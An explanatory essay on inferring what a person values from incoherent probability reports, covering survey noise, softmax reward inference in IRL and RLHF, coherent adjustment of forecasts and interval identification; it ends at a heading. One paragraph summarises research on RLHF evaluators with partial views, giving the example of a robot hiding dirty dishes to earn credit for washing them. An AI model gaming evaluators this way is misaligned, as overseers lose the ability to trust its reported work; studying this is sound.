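Three answers are also too few to estimate d reliably, because the formula describes averages. If she had said 0.25 for any flood instead of 0.22, d would be 0.05 and L about $1,490. If she had said 0.19, d would be 0.11 and L about $3,220. Differences this large are likely. If she recalls three cases for each answer, as in some of the experiments by Sundh and colleagues, the Bayesian sampler implies that repeated answers averaging 0.22 would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. A researcher would have to ask her all three questions about 170 times to estimate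 d with a standard error of 0.02, or about 70 times if she recalls seven cases, and she would start repeating her earlier answers long before that.

Borrowing d from other people doesn't work well either. With the 0.25 from the Irish experiments, her chance of a flood would be (0.22 − 0.25)/0.5, which is negative. It would be better to ask her about many sets of related events and estimate d from all of them, although the topics should probably be similar, given the difference between weather and politics.

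We also can't check the correction with the answers she has already given, because the method chooses d so that the corrected numbers agree. One test would be to ask her separately about rain floods in summer and in winter. The sum of those two answers should exceed 0.18 by another 0.08 on average.

### Noise in the reports of many people

Economists usually have thousands of respondents but only one or two reports from each. They typically start by assuming classical measurement error, in which each report equals the person's belief plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the belief.

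Suppose every homeowner in a town has an L of $1,500 and prices insurance at L times the probability she believes. A graph of prices against true beliefs would have a slope of $1,500. A graph of prices against reports is flatter, because some of the people with the highest reports are there only because of an upward error, and their prices are no higher than their beliefs justify. The slope shrinks to

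L × (variance of beliefs)/(variance of beliefs + variance of errors)

Economists call this attenuation. If errors make up 30% of the variation in reports, the estimated L is 0.7 × $1,500, or $1,050. That much noise is realistic for economic data. Pancost and Schaller (2021), in *Measuring Measurement Error*, studied 2,552 regressions from 323 papers in leading economics and finance journals, and estimated that over 30% of the variation in the average explanatory variable is noise. Reports of beliefs can be noisier. Answers to Choukhmane and Earnest's two questions on stock returns had a correlation of about 0.55, which would mean that nearly half the variation was noise if the errors were classical and independent. The same share of noise in flood reports would reduce the estimated L to about $825.

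Asking everyone twice can correct this. If the errors in the two reports are independent, the reports vary together only because of the underlying beliefs, so their covariance equals the variance of beliefs. The covariance between the price and the second report is L times that variance, so dividing it by the covariance between the two reports gives L. The researcher can then swap the two reports, repeat the calculation and combine the results.

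In *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices*, Méango (2023) considers a related method based on surveys that ask how likely people would be to do something, such as migrate, under various conditions. Someone who gives high probabilities in most scenarios probably differs in taste from someone who gives low ones. Méango proves that researchers can use these answers to allow for differences in taste when they analyse real choices, even if the answers contain classical error.

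Probability reports break the classical assumptions in at least two ways. First, they can't go below 0 or above 1, so errors near the ends of the scale tend to point inwards. If a woman believes the chance of a flood is 0.02 and her error is equally likely to be plus or minus 0.05, she will say 0.07 or, since she can't go negative, 0, so her reports average 0.035 instead of 0.02. Second, people round habitually. Someone who rounds 0.13 to 0.15 in one interview will probably do so in the next, so the errors aren't independent and a second report doesn't expose them.

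The noise model and the Bayesian sampler also violate the assumptions, because d raises low reports and lowers high ones. This narrows the range of reports and makes the graph of prices steeper. If d is 0.08 and homeowners act on their underlying beliefs, the repeated-report method would give $1,500/0.84, or about $1,790, instead of $1,500. The method removes random error but not the systematic error that makes average reports subadditive.

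### Using survival reports to predict deaths

Researchers may be able to correct for systematic errors in reporting without knowing their cause. Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, tried this with a long-running survey of older people in England, which asks respondents for their percentage chance of living another 11 to 15 years. Comerford suggests that a five-point difference between reports reflects a larger difference in belief on some parts of the scale than on others. For example, English respondents seem reluctant to use the ends of the scale, so the difference between 1% and 6% may reflect a larger difference in belief than the one between 40% and 45%.

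When a survey asks people how likely they are to live to a certain age, some give much the same answer whatever the age. Ignoring this can make groups seem to differ in their beliefs when they don't. In the survey Comerford examined, older people seemed more optimistic than younger ones relative to official life tables, by 1.2 percentage points for each year of age. But the survey asked older people about reaching higher ages, and the difference disappeared when Comerford took the age in the question into account.

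Comerford then used the reports of 12,466 people in 2010–11 to predict who would die by 2016–17. Taken at face value, the reports explained 2.8% of the variation in deaths (measured by pseudo R-squared). Adding the rank of each person's answer among those asked about the same age raised this to 6.2%. Someone who says 10% when almost everyone else says more is probably unusually pessimistic, even if 10% isn't exactly what they believe.

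The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. Once the model also included age, sex, ethnicity and home ownership, adding the ranks raised the figure only from 6.6% to 7.3%. Comerford also counted everyone missing from the later survey as dead, although some had presumably stopped taking part. And the effects of rank don't follow the smooth curve that a bent scale would suggest. In the fullest model, people between the 26th and 50th percentiles were 7 points less likely to be counted as dead than those in the bottom 1%, but the groups on either side hardly differed from the bottom 1%.

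Better forecasts also don't prove that the adjusted numbers are what people believed. Comerford acknowledges that if people systematically misjudge their own chances of survival, the adjustment may correct errors in their beliefs as well as errors in their reports. An economist who used the adjusted numbers to estimate people's patience from their savings could be using probabilities that are closer to the truth but further from the beliefs people acted on.

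## Can a model of noisy choice absorb errors in belief?

A researcher can allow for errors in what the homeowner chooses instead of looking for errors in what she reports. The noisy-rational model, which most work on inferring rewards uses, does this with a single number for how reliable people's choices are. The researcher can then ignore mistaken or contradictory beliefs if the errors they cause vary from one choice to the next and balance out. But if the homeowner keeps acting on a different probability from the one the researcher assumes, the estimate of L, the harm of a flood, stays wrong however many choices the researcher sees.

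### Choosing by softmax

The noisy-rational model gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × value). Computer scientists call this formula softmax or Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it logit. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how closely choices follow the values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option nearly every time. With two options, only the difference in value matters:

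chance of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Under this formula, people make minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who never made mistakes would reveal only which option she preferred.

The formula also applies to many kinds of evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) uses it for demonstrating a task, choosing between two courses of action, and stopping a robot partway through. RLHF uses the two-option version, with people comparing two answers from an AI system.

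Computer scientists often treat randomness in choices as mistakes, while economists usually attribute it to tastes or circumstances that the researcher can't see. Rawat and Rust point out that a rational person almost never has a reason to choose at random, so economists assume that she knows something the researcher doesn't. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution (a skewed bell curve), her rational choices look exactly like softmax to the researcher.

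We can't tell from the choices which reading is right, but the difference matters to anyone acting on the homeowner's behalf. If she turns down well-priced cover by mistake, a helpful assistant might buy it for her, but if she turns it down because she needs the cash that week, the assistant should leave her decision alone. Neither reading describes someone who consistently acts on a mistaken probability.

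### Fitting the model to the homeowner

Suppose an insurer offers the homeowner full cover many times at different prices. Cover is worth pL to her, so

chance of buying at price c = 1/(1 + exp(−β(pL − c)))

If L is $1,500, she acts on a probability of 0.22 and β is 0.02 per dollar, she buys 88% of the time at $230, 73% at $280, 50% at $330 and 27% at $380. The price at which she buys half the time reveals pL, here $330. The rate at which her purchases fall as the price rises reveals β. The researcher still has to supply p:

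estimated L = L × (true p)/(assumed p)

Here "true p" means the probability she acts on, whatever the real chance of a flood.

| Probability the researcher assumes | Estimated L |
|---|---|
| 0.30, the sum of her answers for river and rain | $1,100 |
| 0.22, her answer for any flood | $1,500 |
| 0.11, from the local records | $3,000 |
| 0.02, an imaginary national average | $16,500 |

All four rows fit her purchases equally well, with the same β, so more data would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure. The error in the estimate also depends on how rare the event is. If she acts on a probability of 0.22 and the researcher assumes 0.21, the estimate is 5% too high, but if she acts on 0.02 and the researcher assumes 0.01, it is twice what it should be.

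Incoherence can be easier to absorb than a steady error. Suppose the homeowner's probability depends on how she happens to think about floods. Half the time she thinks of "a flood", acts on 0.22 and has a limit of about $330. Otherwise she thinks of the river and the rain separately, acts on 0.30 and has a limit of about $450. If β is 0.05 on each occasion, then over many offers she buys half the time at $390, and her purchases fall more gradually with price than they would with a single limit. The model absorbs this switching by fitting a lower β of about 0.02.

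The researcher still needs the right probability to divide by. Dividing by 0.26, the average of the two probabilities she acts on, gives the correct L of $1,500. Dividing by either of her own totals gives the wrong L, about $1,770 for 0.22 and $1,300 for 0.30. The researcher can't tell from her reports how often she thinks in each way.

RLHF has the same limitation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did and rely on their beliefs about the rest. It assumes that they choose by softmax over the total reward they expect given those beliefs. If the same behaviour always looks the same to the evaluators, then even with infinitely many comparisons the system learns the reward they expect, up to a constant, rather than the reward it actually earned. A robot that shoves dirty dishes into a cupboard could get credit for washing them if the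 evaluator saw only a clean counter. The evaluators' beliefs in this model form a probability distribution, so the result is about false beliefs. Applying it to incoherent ones requires a further assumption about which belief the evaluators use in each comparison.

### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

A model of a person is misspecified if it is wrong in some respect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider some misspecification unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. The noisy-rational model is therefore useful for learning what people want only if small errors in the model do not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

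In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, even a tiny gap between a person's real behaviour and the model's predictions can leave the inferred reward badly wrong. They measured this gap with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. But their proof relies on a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

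Their optimistic result assumes strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for an option never makes it less attractive, and that behaviour always responds enough to rewards to reveal them. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence

where k is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. For someone with false beliefs about what her actions lead to, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in those beliefs. This guarantee can be very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant of proportionality is 40,000. In the flood example, k shrinks with the square of p, so the guarantee is weakest for rare events.

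Experiments gave better results than the guarantee requires. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing small maps with lava traps, who underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go astray. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the gap between the model and the behaviour. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers' model of the players became more accurate, so did their estimate of where the players were trying to land.

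Skalse and Abate (2022) set a stricter test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed unlimited data and asked whether the inferred reward is certain to have the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They also asked whether the order of all policies from best to worst would be the same under both rewards.

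| What is wrong with the softmax model | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The person takes the best action most often and every action sometimes, but not with softmax frequencies | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The probabilities of what each action leads to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

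So softmax is considerably better than assuming perfect choice, which allows for none of these errors. But the probabilities of each action's outcomes include the chance of a flood, which is what's in dispute.

The flood example shows why those probabilities matter. If p is 0.22, the homeowner behaves the same whether a flood costs her $1,500 and a dry year nothing, or a flood costs her $1,000 and a dry year $141, since both average $330. A researcher who assumes 0.22 therefore can't tell which set of costs is right. If the probability were really 0.50, going without insurance would cost her an average of $750 under the first set and about $570 under the second, so she should buy insurance at $650 only under the first.

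The 2022 results require an exact match, but Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct probabilities to give a similar ranking. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measured the size of the errors and concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large ones. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance. Multiplying every reward by 100 creates a large distance without changing what a person would choose. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

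The disagreement is partly about what to expect and partly about what can be guaranteed. Hong and colleagues' optimism seems justified if L is the homeowner's only unknown reward, because the estimate of L improves steadily as the assumed probability approaches the one she acts on. But if the researcher must also learn what a dry year is worth to her, a wrong probability can change which action looks best.

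### Simulated people with known biases

Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so it is hard to check whether an inferred one is correct. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided this problem by simulating people who were short-sighted, optimistic, loss-averse or irrational in some other way. One experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. An observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions.

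Observers who wrongly assumed softmax sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. Observers with the correct model could learn more from irrational people than from rational ones. This was true of every type of irrationality except loss aversion, at least at some strengths and with enough data.

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour, because a rational person may act the same way whatever she wants. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed something about their reward.

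A false belief could help in a similar way. Each extra $100 of harm raises the homeowner's limit by $22 if she acts on a probability of 0.22, but by only $2 if she acts on 0.02. If her choices are equally noisy in both cases, exaggerating the chance of a flood makes L easier to measure, provided the researcher knows the exaggerated probability. Chan and colleagues simulated some errors of belief, including optimism, but the probabilities still added up to 1, so they didn't test incoherent beliefs.

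Ghosal and colleagues tested a compromise that keeps softmax but estimates β for each kind of feedback. They asked people to pursue assigned goals, fitted β to the noise in their behaviour, and then used that β to infer unknown goals. With simulated people who followed softmax, this worked about as well as knowing the true β, and much better than the usual default of β = 1 when the simulated people were very noisy.

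They also found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose the homeowner turns down cover that is worth $100 more to her than its price. If β is 0.02, softmax gives that mistake a probability of 12%. If the researcher assumes β is 0.1, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake can almost rule out the true L. A low β is a sensible precaution when there are few choices to learn from, but it doesn't correct a wrong p.

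Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were optimistic. The optimists overestimated the chances of good outcomes, which is an error in belief. A β fitted for one goal didn't carry over reliably to others, and when the optimism or pessimism was extreme, softmax couldn't reproduce the behaviour well with any reward. This is the most direct evidence that a model of noisy choice can't absorb errors in belief, although the simulation was simple and the simulated people's beliefs were coherent. The homeowner's probabilities shift with how she describes a flood, not with how good the outcome is. But her error also changes from one decision to the next, so it is hard to capture with a single β.

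Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Fitting β helped when people demonstrated a task with deliberately slippery controls, and did no harm when they compared two options, which they did almost perfectly. The homeowner may likewise be more careful when buying insurance than when answering survey questions, so a researcher using both kinds of data should estimate a separate β for each.

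### Letting the noise vary from choice to choice

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes the model of noise more flexible for comparisons in RLHF. If three out of four people prefer a biased answer to the correct one, softmax can fit their choices only by giving the correct answer a reward that is lower by about 1.1/β. Changing β changes the size of that gap, but the correct answer always gets the lower reward.

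Horter and colleagues constructed training data with this three-to-one ratio, covering 29 biases. Models trained with a fixed β chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model without this training. They then had a language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the likely ones. This raised accuracy to 67.6%. Sound preferences can win despite being outnumbered because, under softmax, one sound preference outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large as each of theirs.

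A smaller set of 205 questions included the conjunction fallacy, so this work touches on incoherent beliefs. The method scored 49.2% on this set, compared with about 9 to 10% for a fixed β. But the test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

The method depends on recognising the bias. In the larger data set, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the language model detected best, and by at most one point for the four it detected worst. The questions had correct answers, and the researchers constructed the biased preferences themselves, but there is no known correct value of L to check against. Lowering β also makes the system give less weight to a choice without correcting it. If the homeowner used a distorted probability every time, giving less weight to all her choices would leave the researcher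 with little to learn from.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people consider the whole future when they plan. A model in which people look only a limited distance ahead, depending on the situation, correctly predicted 64.7% of actions on the road, up from 54.9%, and 71.8% on the highway, up from 62.9%. Some of what looked like noise was therefore limited planning. But the inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions didn't much change the account of what people wanted.

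Mistakes can also fade with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a person chooses by softmax and her estimates of the rewards approach the truth, an observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can recover the rewards from how often she takes each action. If the observer assumes only that her choices become nearly as good as possible on average, it can still learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee learning how much better that action is. Someone choosing a film gets feedback every evening, but the homeowner may go decades without a flood, so experience may never correct her beliefs about the risk.

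### When the model is good enough

The noisy-rational model has lasted because it is simple and often works. It adds one number to the theory of perfect choice, and researchers can estimate that number from data. The same formula covers several kinds of feedback. Researchers can use it to identify the best policy even when people's mistakes don't follow softmax exactly. A researcher who only wants to predict the homeowner's purchases under the same conditions can still do without p.

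To estimate L, the researcher needs the probabilities the buyer acts on to scatter evenly around the assumed one. The buyer's choices can partly test this. The insurer could offer the same policy sometimes as "flood cover" and sometimes as "river and rain cover". If she buys half the time at $330 under the first name and at $450 under the second, the difference isn't random error. The insurer could also offer cover for half the loss. The prices at which she buys half the time would then be $165 and $225, so the gap would shrink from $120 to $60, while a slip such as misreading the price would be as large as before.

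If her limits stay the same under both names, softmax is probably an adequate model of her choices, though the check can't detect a steady error in p. If her limits change with the name, a researcher who wants a single p has to find a compromise between her conflicting probabilities.

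## Can incoherent reports be adjusted into coherent ones?

One way to get a single p is to replace the homeowner's three reports with the nearest coherent set. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, her chance of any flood becomes 0.2467, and L, the harm of a flood, is about $1,338. The adjusted set will score better as a forecast whether or not a flood happens, but 0.2467 may not be the probability she used to set her $330 limit.

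### Sharing out the contradiction

Call the adjusted chances of a river flood and a rain flood x and y. Coherence makes the chance of any flood x + y, so the researcher looks for the x and y that minimise

(x − 0.12)² + (y − 0.18)² + (x + y − 0.22)²

Her probabilities for a river flood and a rain flood add up to 0.08 more than her probability for any flood. The solution divides this excess equally, changing each of the three answers by about 0.0267. The chance of a river flood falls to 0.0933, the chance of a rain flood falls to 0.1533, and the chance of any flood rises to 0.2467.

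A weighted average gives the same answer. She has in effect given two estimates of the chance of any flood, 0.22 directly and 0.30 as the sum of two other answers. The sum contains the errors of both answers, so it gets half as much weight as the direct estimate, and the average is (2 × 0.22 + 0.30)/3 = 0.2467.

The adjustment need not be split equally among the reports. Savage wrote that people can usually remove an inconsistency in many ways, "among which the theory gives no guidance for choosing". Lindley, Tversky and Brown tried to supply that guidance in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978). In their method, each report moves in proportion to its error variance, the average squared error the researcher expects in it. They estimated the variances by asking a person for a range around each answer, so the answers with the widest ranges moved the most.

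They also considered measuring changes in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), instead of probabilities. On that scale, going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a much bigger change than going from 0.50 to 0.51, which makes sense if people's answers are more precise near 0 or 1.

| How the researcher adjusts | River | Rain | Any flood | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trust in all three answers | 0.093 | 0.153 | 0.247 | $1,338 |
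| Any-flood answer has half the typical error of the others | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.229 | $1,442 |
| Any-flood answer has twice the typical error of the others | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.273 | $1,207 |
| Equal trust, with changes measured in log-odds | 0.108 | 0.157 | 0.265 | $1,247 |
| Equal trust, but she also puts the chance of a dry year at 0.78 | 0.088 | 0.148 | 0.236 | $1,398 |

The last row shows that the result depends on which questions the interviewer asked. A chance of 0.78 for a dry year adds no information to her 0.22 for a flood, but the method counts it as a fourth report and so gives more weight to the 0.22. Lindley and colleagues allow for correlated errors, which would solve this problem, but the researcher has to know how strong the correlations are.

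### Why the adjusted set is a better forecast

Suppose we score a set of forecasts by squared error. For each event, we square the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Then we add up the squares. A lower total is better.

| What happens | Score of her reports | Score of the adjusted set |
|---|---|---|
| River flood | 1.4152 | 1.4131 |
| Rain flood | 1.2952 | 1.2931 |
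| No flood | 0.0952 | 0.0931 |

The adjusted set's squared error is lower by 0.0021 in every case. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower squared error however events turn out. No set of forecasts has a lower squared error than a coherent set in every case.

We can see why by plotting any three answers as a point in space. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the coherent sets of answers form the triangle with those corners. The score is the squared distance to the corner that comes true. Her reports give a point off the triangle. Moving that point perpendicularly onto the triangle reduces its squared distance to every corner by the square of the distance moved, by Pythagoras' theorem.

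Changing only one of her answers doesn't have this advantage. If we raise the any-flood answer to 0.30, the new set scores worse than her reports in a dry year, and if we lower the rain answer to 0.10, the new set scores worse after a rain flood. The only coherent sets that beat her reports in all three cases put the chance of any flood between about 0.246 and 0.250, so L would be between about $1,318 and $1,343.

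That range is narrow only because we chose squared error. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends de Finetti's result to all continuous proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a person expects the best score only when she states the probability she believes. Absolute error is not proper, because someone who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 but 0.47 if she reports 0.65. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) shows that the result holds under a condition weaker than continuity.

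In the proof by Predd and colleagues, each scoring rule has its own measure of distance, so the nearest coherent set can change with the rule. A common alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the person gave to what happened. The matching distance between a report q and an adjusted value g is

g ln(g/q) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − q))

added up over the three reports. Minimising it gives 0.255 for any flood and an L of about $1,296. The $1,300 pumps that would stop a certain flood are therefore worth buying under squared error but not under the logarithmic score. The theory doesn't say which rule is right for inferring L.

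### Adjusting thousands of reports

Three answers are easy to adjust, but a survey about 30 yes-or-no events and their combinations has over a billion possible outcomes. Osherson and Vardi took on this problem for panels of experts in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*. They proposed pooling all the reports and finding the nearest coherent set by least squares, which they called the coherent approximation principle. A panel's reports may need adjusting even if every member is coherent, because experts who answer different questions can contradict one another.

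Adjusting incoherent reports into coherent ones is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Even checking whether reports are coherent can require working out whether many complicated statements could all be true together. Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a trial solution and gradually stops accepting changes for the worse. This search took many hours for a panel of reasonable size.

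*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2006) presents an approximation that was orders of magnitude faster. It divides the reports into small overlapping groups and makes each group coherent in turn, then repeats this because adjusting one group can make another incoherent. The reports can still conflict when every group is coherent. If someone gives each of three election candidates a 0.4 chance of winning, any two of those answers are compatible, but all three add up to 1.2. Larger groups catch more of these conflicts but take longer to adjust.

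### How much does accuracy improve?

Adjustment is guaranteed to improve the score, but the improvement can be small. For the homeowner, the score improves by about 2% in a dry year and much less in a flood year. The improvement can be greater when the contradictions are larger. Researchers can also use the size of a person's contradictions to decide how much weight to give that person in a group forecast.

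Karvetski and colleagues tested both ideas in 2013. They asked 58 students about 60 general-knowledge topics, with four related statements for each. On the moon landing, for example, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. According to *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, adjusting each person's answers and giving more weight to coherent people improved on a simple average by up to 30% in data from two studies.

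*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang et al., 2011) tested weighting on a much larger scale, using nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the forecasts significantly more accurate than adjustment alone.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports the largest improvement. Fifty British intelligence analysts received an imaginary case in which a detainee belonged to one of four tribes, along with statistics about each tribe. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities and then combining them reduced the average error by 61%. This figure doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed, because it covers both steps and combining several people's answers often helps by itself. The correct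 answers also followed from the statistics by the rules of probability, so coherence was more a part of this task than it is of forecasting floods.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of weighting people's answers by how incoherent they are. They measured incoherence, ι, as the distance from a person's answers to the nearest coherent set. One of the weights is e^(−βι), where the researcher chooses β. The homeowner's ι is 0.046, so her answers get 63% of the weight of a perfectly coherent person's when β = 10, but only 1% when β = 100.

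Collins and colleagues found that weighting generally helped but sometimes made the group less accurate, especially when it strongly favoured the most coherent people. A person's coherence on one task was also of limited use for predicting their accuracy on another. For example, giving the homeowner's coherent neighbour more weight would make their joint forecast worse, because her adjusted answer of 0.2467 is closer to the local records than his 0.30.

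### A better forecast or the belief behind the choice?

These studies compare adjusted probabilities with the facts, but inferring L requires the probability the homeowner used to set her limit, even if it was wrong. A weighted average of her answer and her neighbour's may estimate the flood risk well, but it is not what she believed, so it doesn't help to infer L.

Lindley and colleagues drew this distinction in 1978. Their internal approach estimates the person's own underlying probabilities, treating the reports as imperfect measurements, much as a surveyor treats angles and distances that don't quite fit together. If the errors are independent, equally large and normally distributed around zero, and the researcher has no prior opinion about the person's beliefs, Bayes' rule leads to the least-squares answer. (The estimate may still be rough. If each of the homeowner's answers has a typical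 error of 0.05, her adjusted chance of a flood has a typical error of about 0.04, and L could easily be anywhere from $1,150 to $1,600.)

Their external approach uses the reports as evidence about the event itself. In one of their examples, a person gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3. The internal approach gives 0.65 as an estimate of the person's own probability. An observer who started at 0.5 and expects this person to lean towards the truth should arrive at 0.77. From the observer's point of view, 0.77 is the better forecast, but dividing the person's insurance limit by it would give the wrong L.

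Adjusting "fifty-fifty" answers can improve a forecast without recovering what the person believed. Suppose a student who knows nothing about the moon landing is asked who walked on the moon first, and answers 50% for Armstrong, 50% for Aldrin and 50% for one or the other. Least squares changes these answers to 33%, 33% and 67%. That is a reasonable forecast given the student's ignorance, but the student may never have thought that Armstrong's chance was one in three.

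The geometry does offer some support for using adjustment to find beliefs. Moving the homeowner's reports to the nearest point on the triangle brings them closer to every point on it, not just the corners. So if her beliefs are coherent, the adjusted set as a whole is closer to them than her reports are.

But L depends on only one of the three numbers, and adjustment can make that number less accurate. Suppose she really believes 0.10 for a river flood, 0.12 for a rain flood and 0.22 for any flood. Adjustment cuts the total squared error in her reports from 0.0040 to 0.0019 by improving the first two. But it also raises the third from 0.22, which was exactly right, to 0.2467, and so changes L from the correct $1,500 to $1,338. If Costello and Watts's noise model describes her correctly, her underlying chance of a flood is 0.167, and raising her answer moves it further away. And if her beliefs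 are themselves incoherent, they aren't on the triangle, so the geometric argument doesn't apply.

The best forecast and the person's belief coincide when the reports are a coherent belief plus errors of the kind that least squares assumes, and the researcher would trust the person enough to adopt that belief if it were known. Lindley and colleagues show that the adjusted value then serves as both the forecast and the estimate of the belief. An experienced weather forecaster might come close to meeting these conditions. The homeowner doesn't meet them if she inflates the parts every time, because her errors then don't average to zero.

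A researcher could also show her the contradiction and ask her to resolve it. Lindley and colleagues accept that this could often work, although they think a formal model is useful because it shows what information the adjustment requires. To infer L, the researcher would also have to ask her to reconsider her limit, since a belief she forms today can't explain a limit she set yesterday. If she settles on 0.25 for any flood and raises her limit to $375, L is $1,500. If she instead keeps her limit at $330, L may be $1,320, or she may not be using the probability to set her limit.

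## What can be concluded without choosing a model of the error?

Adjusting the homeowner's answers gave values of L, the harm of a flood, from $1,207 to $1,442, depending on how the researcher measured distance and which answers they trusted. A researcher who can't justify any one of those choices can instead make only assumptions that are easy to believe and report every value of L that fits them. Economists call this partial identification, and they call the reported values the identified set. For example, if the homeowner's beliefs are coherent and each of her three answers is within 5 percentage points of what she believes, L is between $1,222 and $1,650.

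Unlike a margin of error, this range wouldn't shrink with thousands more respondents like her, because it comes from what the researcher doesn't know about the answers rather than from having too few of them. L is also no more likely to lie near the middle of the range than near the ends, since the researcher has assumed nothing about where it falls.

### Intervals for rounded answers

Economists first used this approach on survey probabilities to deal with rounding. Someone who says 30% may mean anything from 25 to 35%, or only 29.5 to 30.5%, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The person's other answers can help. Someone who has also said 5% and 85% evidently doesn't round everything to the nearest 10. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from all their answers in the US Health and Retirement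 Study, and then replaced every answer with an interval.

Giustinelli and colleagues refined the method in their 2018 paper, using seven rounds of the same survey and an average of about 107 answers per person. They classify how a person rounds separately for each subject (health, personal finances and the general economy) and for the middle and ends of the scale, then turn each answer into an interval of the matching width. Someone who answers four questions about finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85 seems to round to the nearest 5 near the ends and the nearest 10 in the middle, so the intervals are 2.5 to 7.5, 25 to 35, 55 to 65 and 82.5 to 87.5. Under Manski and Molinari's rule, the answers of 5 and 85 would have implied rounding to the nearest 5 across the whole scale, and the answer of 30 would have become 27.5 to 32.5.

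Giustinelli and colleagues also normally require two sufficiently exact answers before they class someone as a fine rounder, where Manski and Molinari required one. They prefer to err towards wide intervals because an interval that is too wide makes the conclusions vaguer, but one that is too narrow may leave out the true belief and make the conclusions false.

Ignoring rounding can lead a researcher to infer the wrong preferences. In an example from the same paper, two people round to the nearest 25% and both say they have a 50% chance of living past 75. One actually believes the chance is 40%, while the other believes it is 60% and works longer hours because of it. A researcher who takes the answers literally sees two people with the same beliefs making different choices, and may conclude that one of them enjoys leisure more.

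Intervals based on rounding habits can still be too narrow. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, checked them with his earlier test, which compares a stated chance with the lowest and highest values the same person named. If those values imply a chance of 90% and the person says 60%, Gouret concludes that their belief covers at least 60 to 90%. The usual rule for multiples of 10 would allow only 55 to 65%. On all three topics he studied (income, the stock market and Social Security benefits), more than half of the answers of 50% implied a wider range than this rule allows, as did a statistically significant share of answers at other multiples of 10.

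Gouret in effect uses a contradiction to measure how vague a belief is. The homeowner gave any flood a probability of 0.22 when asked directly, but her answers about its parts imply 0.30, so on his reading her belief covers at least the range from 0.22 to 0.30. L could then be anywhere from $1,100 to $1,500, and possibly lower or higher.

### When no coherent belief fits

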